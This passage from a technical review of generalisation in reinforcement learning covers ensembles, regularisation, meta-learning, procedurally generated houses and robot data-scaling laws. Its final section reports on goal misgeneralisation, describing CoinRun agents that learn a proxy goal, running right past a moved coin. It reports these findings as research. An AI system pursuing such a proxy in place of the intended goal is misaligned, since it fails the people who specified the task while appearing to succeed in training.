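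J_epistemic(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M|D).

If the prior is correct, this equals the policy's expected return at test time. A policy that maximises it is therefore the best anyone could do with the same training experience. Three facts about POMDPs then carry over to generalisation:

- The best policy usually needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about M.
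- The best memoryless policy may have to be random.
- The best policy may take actions that are not optimal in any single possible environment, as peeking is in the zoo.

The zookeeper example also shows why memory helps. If the zookeeper can leave a wrong enclosure and still has time to peek, it can try the map first and succeed in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 99% of new zoos.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a reliable substitute. An agent should go straight to the exit in a maze like those it knows, but explore in an unfamiliar one. A bonus for random behaviour does not depend on how much the agent knows, and Ghosh and colleagues construct cases where such a bonus fails badly.

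### LEEP

Nobody can write down the true posterior for a game that the agent sees as pixels, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), has four steps:

1. Draw n new sets of levels from the training levels, with replacement. The sets overlap, but each leaves out some levels and repeats others.
2. Train one policy on each set with PPO.
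3. During training, penalise each policy for disagreeing with a combined policy. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.
4. At test time, use the combined policy. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three members give "left" a probability of 90% at a junction and the fourth gives "right" 90%. Averaging their probabilities would give left 70%. LEEP's rule gives each direction 50%, so an option remains likely if even one member gives it a high probability. The penalty discourages tricks that work only in one member's levels, since the other members' choices will not match them.

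With four policies and 200 training levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO, with less variation between runs. Ghosh and colleagues chose these four games because earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in them, so gains elsewhere may be smaller. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO in Maze, though by less than LEEP did, and replacing the maximum with an average made LEEP worse.

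LEEP's four policies only roughly represent the agent's uncertainty. Its theory also concerns memoryless policies, so the agent is trained to act randomly where that helps rather than to rule out options one by one.

### Making levels harder to memorise

Methods that need less computation change how a single network trains. Cobbe and colleagues compared several of them by training agents on 500 CoinRun levels. Without any of these methods, their deeper network solved only 80% of new levels.

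A larger network is the first thing to try. In CoinRun, larger networks did better on new levels, even though they have more room to store separate solutions. Expanding a network from three residual blocks (groups of layers) to five and doubling the channels in each layer improved results further. Gains then diminished as training time rose. Cobbe and colleagues don't explain why size helps, and the result may not hold for large pretrained models.

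A weight penalty, also called L2 regularisation, adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. A weight then stays large only if it increases reward enough to offset the penalty, which is less likely if it helps in just one level. The best penalty strength was 10⁻⁴. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. It worked best with a 10% chance of switching off each unit, but it reduced the gap less than the weight penalty did and needed longer training.

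Image augmentation changes the observation without changing the right action. Cobbe and colleagues used a version of Cutout, which covers random rectangles of the screen with random colours. The rectangles sometimes hide a patch of background that identifies a level, so the agent has to find other cues. Augmentation helps most when the changes resemble differences between scenes that the agent should ignore, and Cobbe and colleagues expect the best choice of augmentation to vary between environments. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs using averages over the current batch of training data, also gave a clear improvement.

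Added randomness helped more than any of these. Cobbe and colleagues sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one in some runs, and in others raised PPO's entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping several actions probable. Either way, the agent can no longer replay an exact sequence of button presses and has to learn to recover from unexpected events. These runs lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as those with the weight penalty, because learning was slower. Cobbe and colleagues expect less benefit in environments that are already unpredictable. They also report that random starts and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorisation in Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiments with grid mazes.

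The methods do not add up neatly. Combining Cutout, batch normalisation and the weight penalty was only slightly better than using the best of them alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Attempts to combine added randomness with the other methods had little success, for unknown reasons. Bertran and colleagues also used 500 CoinRun levels, and their average returns out of 10 fit this picture:

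| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation only | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| With weight penalty | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| With weight penalty and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| Policy ensemble | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited training levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

Adding the weight penalty to a network that already had batch normalisation narrowed the gap, but almost entirely by lowering the training score. Cutout improved the score on new levels. The ensemble in the table divides the training levels into groups and trains a policy for each group on top of a shared network. The agent plays all the levels using the average of these policies, during training as well as testing, so the other policies outweigh a blind jump that suits one group. Scores on new levels were worse when each policy collected its own experience instead. The ensemble's lead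 over Cutout is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, and none of the methods came close to the agent trained on unlimited levels.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) introduces a penalty that favours networks that compute simpler functions. With 500 training levels, the penalty improved the final test score in three Procgen games and sped up learning in a fourth.

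### Copying a trained policy into an ensemble

An ensemble can also be built after training. In policy distillation, a new network learns to reproduce the action probabilities of a trained teacher policy on a set of recorded states. The copy sometimes does better than its teacher in new scenes. Weltevrede, Zanger and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, and found that training several copies from different random starting weights and averaging their outputs improves generalisation. The copies all match the teacher on the recorded states, but their errors on unfamiliar states differ, so averaging partly cancels them out.

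They prove a bound for the case where test scenes are transformed versions of training scenes, for example rotated ones, and the right action stays the same:

J(π*) − J(π_N) ≤ K · (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

Here π* is the optimal policy, π_N is the average of N copies, and J is return in the test scenes. κ measures how far a test transformation can be from the nearest one in training. K, C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on factors such as the environment, the networks and the recorded data. The first term shrinks with more varied data, and the second shrinks with more copies. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and a teacher that is optimal in all the training scenes, so it does not show whether the advice works without these conditions.

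In a simulated robot-arm task, averaging copies of an agent improved its test score. The arm had to reach a target, with its shoulder at one of four positions around the target in training and at any position in testing. All the agents scored about 1.17 in training. In testing, a single copy scored 0.78, an average of 10 copies scored 0.86, and an average of 100 scored 0.98. Doubling the number of training positions to eight raised a single copy's test score to 1.11, so adding new scenes, when they are available, can help more than averaging a hundred copies.

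More training scenes often aren't available, but the agent can still collect more varied data from the scenes it has. Weltevrede and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent must pass through doorways to reach a goal. They recorded an already trained agent, the teacher, starting from many places in its training scenes, including places it would not normally visit. Ten networks trained to copy the teacher from these recordings, and used together, did significantly better in new scenes than the teacher. The recordings added only about 12% to the number of environment steps. The method suits a developer who already has a good policy and can still run it in the training scenes. However, running ten networks for every decision takes more computing power, which a robot may not have to spare.

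### Practising where the agent doesn't need to go

An agent can gain from training on states it never needs to visit. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, using a small cross-shaped world with the goal at the centre. Each of the four training scenes has a different background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. An agent that practises only the best route sees each colour with just one correct action, such as "down" on one background and "left" on another. It can therefore solve every training scene from the colour alone, but it fails when the background is white.

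When the agent practises from all four arms in every scene, each colour appears with all four correct actions. Colour then no longer predicts the correct action, so the agent has to use its own position. A PPO agent trained this way learned to handle the white background, even though the wider practice added no new colours.

This practice reduces the accuracy of the agent's value estimates. DQN estimates the value of an action from the reward it brings plus the estimated value of the next state. If exploration leads to a state from which the agent has hardly ever tried to reach the goal, the estimate for that state is little better than a guess, and the error spreads to earlier states. In Four Rooms, adding random moves to a DQN agent's training data slightly improved its performance in new scenes but made its value estimates less accurate.

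Explore-Go, a method for reducing memorisation, starts each training episode with a random number of exploration steps. The agent then treats wherever it ends up as the start of the episode and tries to reach the goal as usual. It learns only from this second part, where its own actions produce reliable estimates. With 200 training scenes in Four Rooms, Explore-Go improved both DQN and PPO on scenes whose combination of goal and doorways had not appeared in training. Another method, which explored throughout the episode, visited more of the training scenes but had larger value errors and did worse on new ones.

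All these comparisons count the exploration steps, so Explore-Go did better despite learning from less data. However, most of the tests involved reaching a place or a position. The exploration phase would be harder to use where a few careless moves can end the episode, as in CoinRun. The experiments also don't fully separate the effect of accurate values from the effect of varied starting points.

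### Learning within a new scene

All these methods are meant to give the agent a policy that already works when it enters a new scene. An agent with memory can also use what happens in that scene, even though its network weights stay frozen.

Training for this is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to learn. The best-known large demonstration is *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). Its agent, AdA, trained in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Many tasks had hidden rules. For instance, bringing two particular objects together might make both disappear and a third appear, and AdA had to discover which pair it needed. In training, it got up to six attempts per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world was reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory, so it could experiment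 in early attempts and use what it learned in later ones.

When given more attempts, AdA scored higher on its last attempt in more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. It typically tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. With only one attempt, it scored as well as an agent trained only on single attempts, so learning to adapt had not made its first try worse. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated attempts about as fast as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. It failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, which was very rare in its training.

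Memory alone does not produce this ability. Bertran and colleagues point out that a record of past observations can help an agent work out what is happening in a new level, but can also help it recognise an old one. Cobbe and colleagues' maze agents had memory and still needed an enormous number of mazes to close their gap. AdA's training made experimenting worthwhile because its tasks were too numerous and varied to memorise. Even so, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million. The type of memory also mattered. A plain recurrent network, which compresses everything into one running summary, failed to adapt, while networks that could look back at individual past moments succeeded.

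Recent work has reduced the compute that memory needs and made it easier to train. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) replaces the full history with a fixed-size summary. The paper reports that in a task called Key-to-Door, the agent's success at the door rose from about 15% on its first attempt to more than 80% on its ninth, because it reused the layout it had found. Without the summary, success stayed near its first-attempt level. *METTA* (2026) describes another memory system, which beat earlier methods by a large margin on ML10 and ML45, two benchmarks of simulated robot-arm tasks.

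Teaching the agent to use its memory is also difficult. An expert that can see the hidden facts has no need to explore, so the agent cannot learn exploration by copying it directly. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) therefore lets the agent act first. At a randomly chosen moment, the expert takes over from the agent's current position, and the agent learns to connect its own history with the expert's next actions.

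The theory of the epistemic POMDP also favours agents with memory, but it describes a slightly different problem from meta-reinforcement learning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that meta-reinforcement learning assumes a known distribution of environments to practise on. The epistemic POMDP has only one true environment, and the uncertainty comes from having seen too little of it. A developer with 200 levels and no way to make more cannot simply train an agent the way AdA was trained.

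Memory also helps robots built on large pretrained models, though this evidence is separate from the results on networks trained from scratch. *MEM* (2026) added short-term memory to policies that take camera images and written instructions. After a failed attempt, a robot with memory could change the height of its grasp or try opening a door in the other direction, while policies without memory kept making the same mistake.

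## How many training scenes to use, and how they should differ

In CoinRun, training on an unlimited supply of levels led to better performance on new levels than any of the methods for reducing memorisation. Simulated houses and real kitchens cost far more than generated game levels, so robot developers have to decide how many scenes are worth paying for and how those scenes should differ. They can't rely on the CoinRun curve to decide this, because the number of scenes needed varies so much from task to task.

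### From ten houses to ten thousand

In 2022, simulators for household robots had few scenes, because artists had to design each one or a team had to scan a real building. Two widely used collections, AI2-iTHOR and RoboTHOR, had 120 and 89. Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) built ProcTHOR, a program that generates furnished houses. It starts from a specification, such as one bedroom, one bathroom, a kitchen and a living room, and then works roughly as follows:

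1. It draws an outline for the house, divides it into rooms and connects them with doors.
2. It chooses the lighting, which can imitate different times of day.
3. It furnishes the rooms from a library of 1,633 objects. Things that belong together, such as a dining table and four chairs, arrive as a group.
4. It hangs pictures on the walls and puts small objects on surfaces, such as cups on a kitchen counter.

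A workstation with four graphics cards produced 10,000 houses in an hour. Deitke and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 houses to test how much adding houses helps. Each agent had to find an object of a named type using only colour images from its camera. Its image encoder came from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned pictures. Each agent trained until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes.

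They then tested the agents, without further training, in four collections of scenes that ProcTHOR had not generated. ArchitecTHOR contains houses designed by artists, AI2-iTHOR contains single rooms, RoboTHOR has distinctive wall panels and floors, and HM3D contains 3D scans of real buildings. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

| Training houses | ArchitecTHOR | RoboTHOR | HM3D | AI2-iTHOR |
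|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 | 28.7 |
| 100 | 18.6 | 20.9 | 10.4 | 42.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 53.0 |
| 10,000 | 27.0 | 44.5 | 9.7 | 64.9 |

On RoboTHOR and AI2-iTHOR, every tenfold increase in training houses raised success by 11 to 13 points. However, going from 100 to 1,000 houses slightly lowered success on ArchitecTHOR and more than halved it on HM3D. The results have no error bars, and ArchitecTHOR contains only ten houses, so the drop there could easily be due to chance.

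In two separate experiments, agents trained on 10,000 generated ProcTHOR houses succeeded in only about a tenth of HM3D episodes. In one of these experiments, further training on HM3D's own training scenes raised the success rate from 9% to 53%. The generated houses evidently lacked something that HM3D's scanned scenes contained, and adding more generated houses did not make up for it.

Because every agent stopped training at 80%, the differences in the table do not come from some agents having learned their own houses better than others. But an agent with 10,000 houses probably needed more practice to reach 80% than an agent with ten, so the ProcTHOR experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of more houses from the benefit of longer training. In CoinRun, by contrast, every agent had the same amount of practice.

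### A very broad space of tasks

The ProcTHOR agents had the same job in every house. An earlier DeepMind project varied the job as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment for up to three players. Each XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps, with starting positions for the players and for movable objects such as spheres and pyramids. The game gives each player a goal that the others cannot see.

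Goals are built from simple relations, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the opponent can see me". Each relation φ is either true (1) or false (0) in the current state s. A goal has one or more options, and each option is a list of relations that must hold together. At every time step the player earns

r(s) = maxᵢ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s),

where i runs over the options and j over the relations in an option. The player gets 1 if at least one option holds in full, and 0 otherwise. Hide and seek needs just one relation for each player: the seeker earns reward while it sees the hider, and the hider earns reward while it is out of sight.

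About 200 relations were available. Goals with three options of three relations each allow more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. A landscape of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible forms. The parts also affect each other's difficulty. "Be near the purple sphere" requires no action if the player starts beside the sphere, but may require a long search if it is out of sight.

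The agent trained on about 700,000 games, none of which was a version of Capture the Flag, and could play Capture the Flag the first time it encountered it. It also earned some reward in every test task that people could solve. That standard is easy to meet, since a player can earn some reward by meeting its goal for a single time step, but the tasks were very varied for the time. AdA, the agent that learned to experiment within a new task, later trained in an extended version of XLand.

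Reinforcement learning on a broad but fixed distribution of XLand tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. Stooke and colleagues had to keep adjusting the tasks to the agent's progress, and found this much better than drawing them uniformly. An agent learns nothing from some randomly drawn goals, such as "see the purple sphere or do not see it", because it earns full reward whatever it does.

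### Power laws on real robots

Varying the training scenes is harder with real robots than with simulated ones, because somebody has to carry equipment to every new place. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much that effort helps. Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 test episodes on a robot arm.

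People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper that had a camera attached, so the robot did not have to be present. A policy then learned to imitate the demonstrations. It used DINOv2, a large image network pretrained on other pictures, which was trained further along with the rest of the policy. Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tips it over a mug and puts it down on a coaster. In the other, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad.

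For each task, Lin and colleagues varied the training data in three ways, using 32 objects in one place, the same object in 32 places, or 32 places that each had their own object. (For the pouring task, one "object" means a bottle and a mug.) They recorded 120 demonstrations for each object or place, then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32. Each policy had 40 test trials with objects or in places that were not in its training data. The tester shuffled the order of the policies at each starting position and gave every step of the task up to 3 points. The score is the total points divided by the maximum, so it falls between 0 and 1, and the error is 1 minus the score.

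The error fell roughly as a power law:

error = β · X^α

Here X is the number of training objects, places or pairs, β sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how steeply it falls. If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line with slope α. Fitting such lines to the scores that Lin and colleagues list gives these exponents:

| What varied | Pouring | Mouse |
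|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Places, with one object | −0.84 | −0.47 |
| Places, each with its own object | −0.58 | −0.68 |

The exponent for objects is −0.70, so doubling their number multiplies the error by 2^(−0.70), or about 0.62. The exponent for places is −0.47, so halving the error takes more than four times as many places. Each exponent is based on only six points, so the differences between them may not mean much.

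The combined case matters most in practice, because a robot in a new home faces a new room and new objects together. In this case, the pouring error fell from 0.95 with one pair to 0.13 with 32. Improvement was much slower in the ProcTHOR experiment, where using a thousand times as many houses reduced the failure rate on RoboTHOR only from 91.5% to 55.5%. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. For example, the pouring robot learned from demonstrations and the ProcTHOR agents from reward, and only the ProcTHOR agents were trained in generated scenes and tested in scenes of a different origin.

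Adding more demonstrations in the same places helped much less. Lin and colleagues recorded four objects in each of 16 places and varied only the total number of demonstrations. The pouring score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 800, but was no higher with 6,400, at 0.73. Scores on the mouse task also levelled off at around 800 demonstrations.

Based on these findings, the researchers decided to collect 50 demonstrations with one object in each of 32 places, and they tested this plan on folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both tasks in one afternoon. In eight new places, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of trials with towels and 90% with chargers. Success rates were well below average in some places. In the pouring task, for example, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials overall but in only 40% in one of the eight places.

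The recipe also depends on the pretrained image network. The same architecture with random starting weights, trained on half of the demonstrations from 32 pairs, scored 0.03 on pouring, compared with 0.90 for the pretrained version. Smaller pretrained networks scored 0.81 and 0.66. Thirty-two places would not have been enough for a network that started without pretraining, like those that learned CoinRun.

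### Does the curve flatten?

If a power law held indefinitely, a developer could make the error as small as they liked by collecting enough scenes. Lin and colleagues calculated that reducing the error to 0.01 in the mouse task would take 1,191 places, each with its own object. That is 37 times as many as they had, and they did not test the prediction. Their fitted line is also only approximate within the measured range. For a single place-object pair, it gives an error of 1.26, although the error cannot exceed 1.

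Some error may remain however many scenes the policy sees. A camera may not show enough detail, for example, or the demonstrations may contain small mistakes. The usual way to allow for this is to add a constant:

error = E + β · X^α

E is the irreducible error, which more scenes of the same kind cannot remove. Lin and colleagues accept that it exists but leave it out because six points are too few to fit three numbers reliably.

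In a later study, *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that the curve does flatten. They trained a robot to handle a named object among similar ones. An object detector draws a box around the target in the camera image, and the policy learns to act on whatever is in the box. They varied the number of training objects from 1 to 16, repeated most settings with five random choices of objects, and tested each policy on 16 new objects with 30 trials each. They fitted four kinds of curve to the error in two tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching a drink.

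An exponential curve fitted best in both tasks. In the rubbish task, a curve with a positive lower limit came second and the power law last. Wu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of more objects saturates. They object that a power law implies growth without bound, but if the error follows a power law, the score only approaches 100%, more and more slowly.

Their evidence for a permanent limit is weaker than the word "saturating" suggests. They fitted each curve to results from only five different numbers of objects. In the drink task, the curve with a lower limit and the power law were practically tied on AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Wu and colleagues list the exponential separately from the curve with a lower limit, so the exponential presumably has no such limit. If so, error under the exponential eventually falls faster than under a power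 law. Their score also gives points for speed, so a robot that always succeeds but works slowly still has an error above zero.

The two studies agree well within the range they measured. Power laws fitted to the box-guided policies have exponents of −0.76 and −0.72, close to the −0.70 for objects in the earlier study, though the 95% intervals are wide (−0.99 to −0.53 in the rubbish task). The studies disagree about what happens beyond the data, which a developer planning a larger collection needs to know.

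In an invented example, a robot has an error of 0.50 after training in 4 scenes and 0.25 after training in 16. The developer wants to reduce the error to 0.10.

If E is 0, the exponent is −0.5, because a fourfold increase in scenes halved the error. The curve is then error = 1/√X, where X is the number of scenes, and the error falls to 0.10 at 100 scenes.

Now suppose that E is 0.05. The part of the error that scenes can remove fell from 0.45 to 0.20, so a fourfold increase multiplies it by 4/9. The exponent is ln(4/9)/ln 4, or about −0.585, and β is about 1.01. To reach a total error of 0.10, the removable part has to fall to 0.05:

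X = (1.0125/0.05)^(1/0.585) ≈ 171 scenes.

If E is 0.10, the error approaches 0.10 but never reaches it, however many scenes are used. All three curves pass through the same two measured points, but 100 scenes are needed under one curve, 171 under another, and something other than more scenes under the third.

The developer can't easily tell which curve is right by collecting somewhat more data. At 64 scenes, four times as many as the developer has, the three predicted errors are 0.125, 0.139 and 0.156. With 40 independent pass-or-fail trials, the number Lin and colleagues gave each policy, the standard error for error rates near these is about 0.055. The developer would need about 500 trials, mostly in different test scenes, before the highest and lowest predictions differed by two standard errors.

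Checking how closely a policy's actions match a person's on recorded demonstrations takes less work than testing the policy on a robot, but it can mislead. Lin and colleagues found that one policy matched people's actions better than another but did worse on the robot, scoring 0.72 against 0.90.

### What should vary

A hundred kitchens can differ in wallpaper, counter height or the pans on the stove. The ProcTHOR results on HM3D suggest that the kind of difference can matter more than the number of scenes, but they don't show which differences were missing. A November 2026 study separates two kinds of variety.

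Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started from π0.5, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They gave it further training with rewards in MolmoSpaces, a simulator of homes, where it had to pick up household objects. Before this training it succeeded in about 30% of attempts. They used three training methods:

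- The simplest method continues to train the policy on its own successful attempts.
- Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward an action will lead to. The robot considers 32 possible actions and takes the one with the highest estimate.
- OGPO also trains a critic, but uses it to adjust the policy itself.

One experiment compared variety in scenes with variety in objects. Some agents trained with one type of object, a box, in up to 16 scenes. Others trained with up to eight types of object, each in one scene. All the agents were then tested on boxes in eight new scenes and on eight new types of object.

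Each kind of variety helped most with new examples of the same kind. When both groups had eight training tasks, the agents with more scenes did 6.6 percentage points better in new scenes than the agents with more objects, but 9.4 points worse on new objects.

Varying the objects worked better overall than varying the scenes. With OGPO, training on more objects raised the agent above its starting level in both tests, whereas training on boxes in 16 scenes barely did so on new objects. Korniak and colleagues' explanation is that a new scene mostly changes what the camera sees, while a new object often needs a different grasp. Picking up boxes in 16 rooms teaches the robot only how to pick up boxes, while practising on varied objects teaches it several grasps and also shows it several rooms.

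After training with best-of-N on one or four objects, the robot was worse at picking up new objects than before the extra training, but after training on eight it was better than before. Unlike a network trained from scratch, a pretrained policy already has abilities beyond the training tasks, and narrow training can damage them. Best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so the loss here must come from a critic that picks the wrong actions for unfamiliar objects.

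In their largest experiment, they increased both kinds of variety together, up to 12 objects, each in 12 scenes. The best gains over the starting policy were 58 points on familiar objects in new scenes and 39 points on new objects. The gains depended on which objects they had added. With best-of-N, success at picking up wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 tasks to 144. The larger set was the first to include bottle-like objects, such as soap dispensers. Under OGPO, success with forks and knives rose early, once the training set included spatulas, but later additions helped little.

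These tests took place in simulation, and every scene in the scene-variety group contained the same type of object, a box. Boxes are easy to recognise and have few awkward features, so scenes might matter more for an object that is hard to see against its surroundings. The real-robot results also give some reason to doubt that varying the objects always matters more than varying the scenes. Lin and colleagues' robots scored above 0.8 on new objects in both tasks after training with eight objects, but only 0.69 and 0.60 in new places after training in eight places. All the objects belonged to one category, such as bottles, so the robot could use much the same grasp for each.

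The number of objects is a crude measure even when objects are the right thing to vary. Wu and colleagues trained 20 policies on different random sets of eight objects. The results varied considerably, and policies did better when their sets covered more shapes and had a similar number of objects of each shape. Shape mattered a lot in the rubbish task, where the items had very different forms, and much less among drinks.

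Scenes can differ without new objects or rooms. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025) studied changes in camera position, lighting and clutter. Their method trains the network to represent several pictures of the same frozen moment alike, and pictures of different moments differently. It doesn't need a demonstration for each variation. The pictures can come from a simulator without realistic physics, because nothing in them has to move.

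Changes in camera position were difficult to handle. With ten pictures of each moment, success from new viewpoints rose from 27% to 43% as the number of simulated scenes increased from 100 to 10,000. With 10,000 scenes, it rose from 38% to 48% as the number of pictures per moment increased from five to 20. Success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Yang and colleagues suggest that viewpoint may therefore need more variety than lighting or clutter, but this is an interpretation of the curves, since they did not measure how much data each would need to reach the same success rate. The suggestion is plausible because moving the camera changes where everything appears in the image, including the robot's own arm.

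Large collections often have little variety in camera position. DROID, a widely used set of robot recordings, shows each moment from only two positions. Adding thousands of such recordings can still leave a robot unprepared for a camera on the other side of the table.

### Spending a fixed budget

A team that can record only a certain number of demonstrations has to decide where to record them. Lin and colleagues list scores that let us compare policies trained on nearly the same number of demonstrations, spread over different numbers of places. Each place had its own object, and the tests used new places and new objects.

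| Total demonstrations | Places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring score | Mouse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 900 | 8 | 113 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| About 900 | 16 | 56 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| About 900 | 32 | 28 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| About 225 | 4 | 56 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| About 225 | 8 | 28 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| About 225 | 16 | 14 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| About 225 | 32 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With about 900 demonstrations, spreading them over more places helped every time. With about 225, the best number of places was 8 for pouring and 16 for the mouse task, and scores were lower with 32 places in both tasks. Seven demonstrations per place were apparently too few to learn the movements. Each score comes from one policy and 40 trials, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but the pattern is the same for both tasks.

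Collecting more than the recommended 50 demonstrations per place therefore brings little benefit, and a team with a small budget can collect somewhat fewer. Lin and colleagues expect tasks that need more dexterity to require more demonstrations. Wu and colleagues arrive at a similar figure from their own data, with about 16 types of object and 50 demonstrations of each.

Adding a place and recording a demonstration take different amounts of time, so the budget should be in hours. In a made-up example, reaching and setting up a new place takes 30 minutes, and each demonstration takes one minute. A place with 50 demonstrations then takes 80 minutes, and a place with 120 takes 150. Forty hours is enough for 30 places with 50 demonstrations each or 16 places with 120 each. If the extra demonstrations add nothing and the error follows the curve 1/√X from the earlier example, the first plan gives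 an error of 0.18 and the second 0.25.

The collection time needed also depends on E, the error at which the curve levels off, which is uncertain. Under the same assumptions, with 50 demonstrations per place, reaching an error of 0.10 takes about 133 hours if E is 0 and 228 hours if E is 0.05. If E is 0.10, no amount of collection would reach that target. In that case, the team would do better to spend some of its budget on a better camera, a larger pretrained network or a kind of variety that the existing scenes lack.

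When new places are very hard to add, a team can record several objects in each. Lin and colleagues found that this helped when there were few places, but made almost no difference with 16. Other kinds of variety are easy to add once the team is on site. Lin and colleagues advise starting every demonstration with the gripper at a different height and angle, so that the policy doesn't depend too much on one starting position. Yang and colleagues moved their cameras after every ten demonstrations. Pictures of still scenes are even easier to collect, and can cover viewpoints and lighting that the demonstrations miss.

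The team also has to decide which differences to add first. Korniak and colleagues' results suggest adding new scenes if the robot will handle one product in many warehouses, and new objects that need different grasps if it will handle many products in one warehouse. If the team doesn't know which to expect, it can spend a small part of the budget on a pilot and test separately with new places, new objects and new camera positions. The next demonstrations are most likely to help if they vary whatever caused the largest drop in performance.

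After each round of collection, the team can train three policies, on a quarter, half and all of its training places, and test them in the same held-out places. This needs no new demonstrations. If going from half the places to all of them still reduces the error by about a third, as the power laws for real robots would suggest, more places are probably worth adding. If the error hardly changes, the team should examine the remaining failures before collecting data in more places.

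## How agents learn shortcuts and wrong goals despite varied training

An agent can learn the wrong rule and still do as well on held-out scenes as on its training scenes. Held-out scenes usually come from the same generator as the training scenes, so they share any regularity that the generator puts in every scene. In ordinary CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that simply runs right gets as much reward on new levels as one that heads for the coin.

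Running to the right is a shortcut, a decision rule that works in training because of a coincidental regularity and fails when that regularity is gone. Suppose that the shortcut fails in a fraction ε of the training scenes, loses d points of return on average in each of those, and does as well as the intended rule everywhere else. Then

J(π_intended, C_train) − J(π_shortcut, C_train) = ε · d.

This formula does not include the number of scenes. If ε is zero, the agent loses nothing by using the shortcut, whether it trains on 100 levels or 100 million. Varying the backgrounds, platforms and saws makes levels harder to memorise but does not change the coin's position.

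Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires this kind of variety, because it teaches the agent to cross any level, a skill the agent can then use to go to the wrong place. Without variety, the agent learns routines that break down in a new level, which is a capability failure. Goal misgeneralisation also requires a proxy goal, and most real problems meet both conditions. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends mainly on which goal is easier to learn with its network and training algorithm.

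### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In the original CoinRun experiments, training on 16,000 levels nearly closed the gap between training and held-out scores. Langosco's agents still generally ran past the coin when it was placed at a random reachable spot.

An agent that runs to the right will still bump into some coins, so its success rate is hard to interpret on its own. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so seeing it may have had some effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different algorithm, a network with memory, a pool of about 100 million training levels and ten random seeds. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was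 visible or invisible.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later measured the effect in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels. An agent trained like Langosco's took the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that chose at random among rightward moves and jumps. The standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, so the agent did better than the baseline. But it could have done so without reacting to the coin, because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper promotes a proprietary method, which raised the success rate to 71.7% after a person had picked the right goal from two candidates. Its baseline also differs from Langosco's, so the two comparisons are not quite equivalent.

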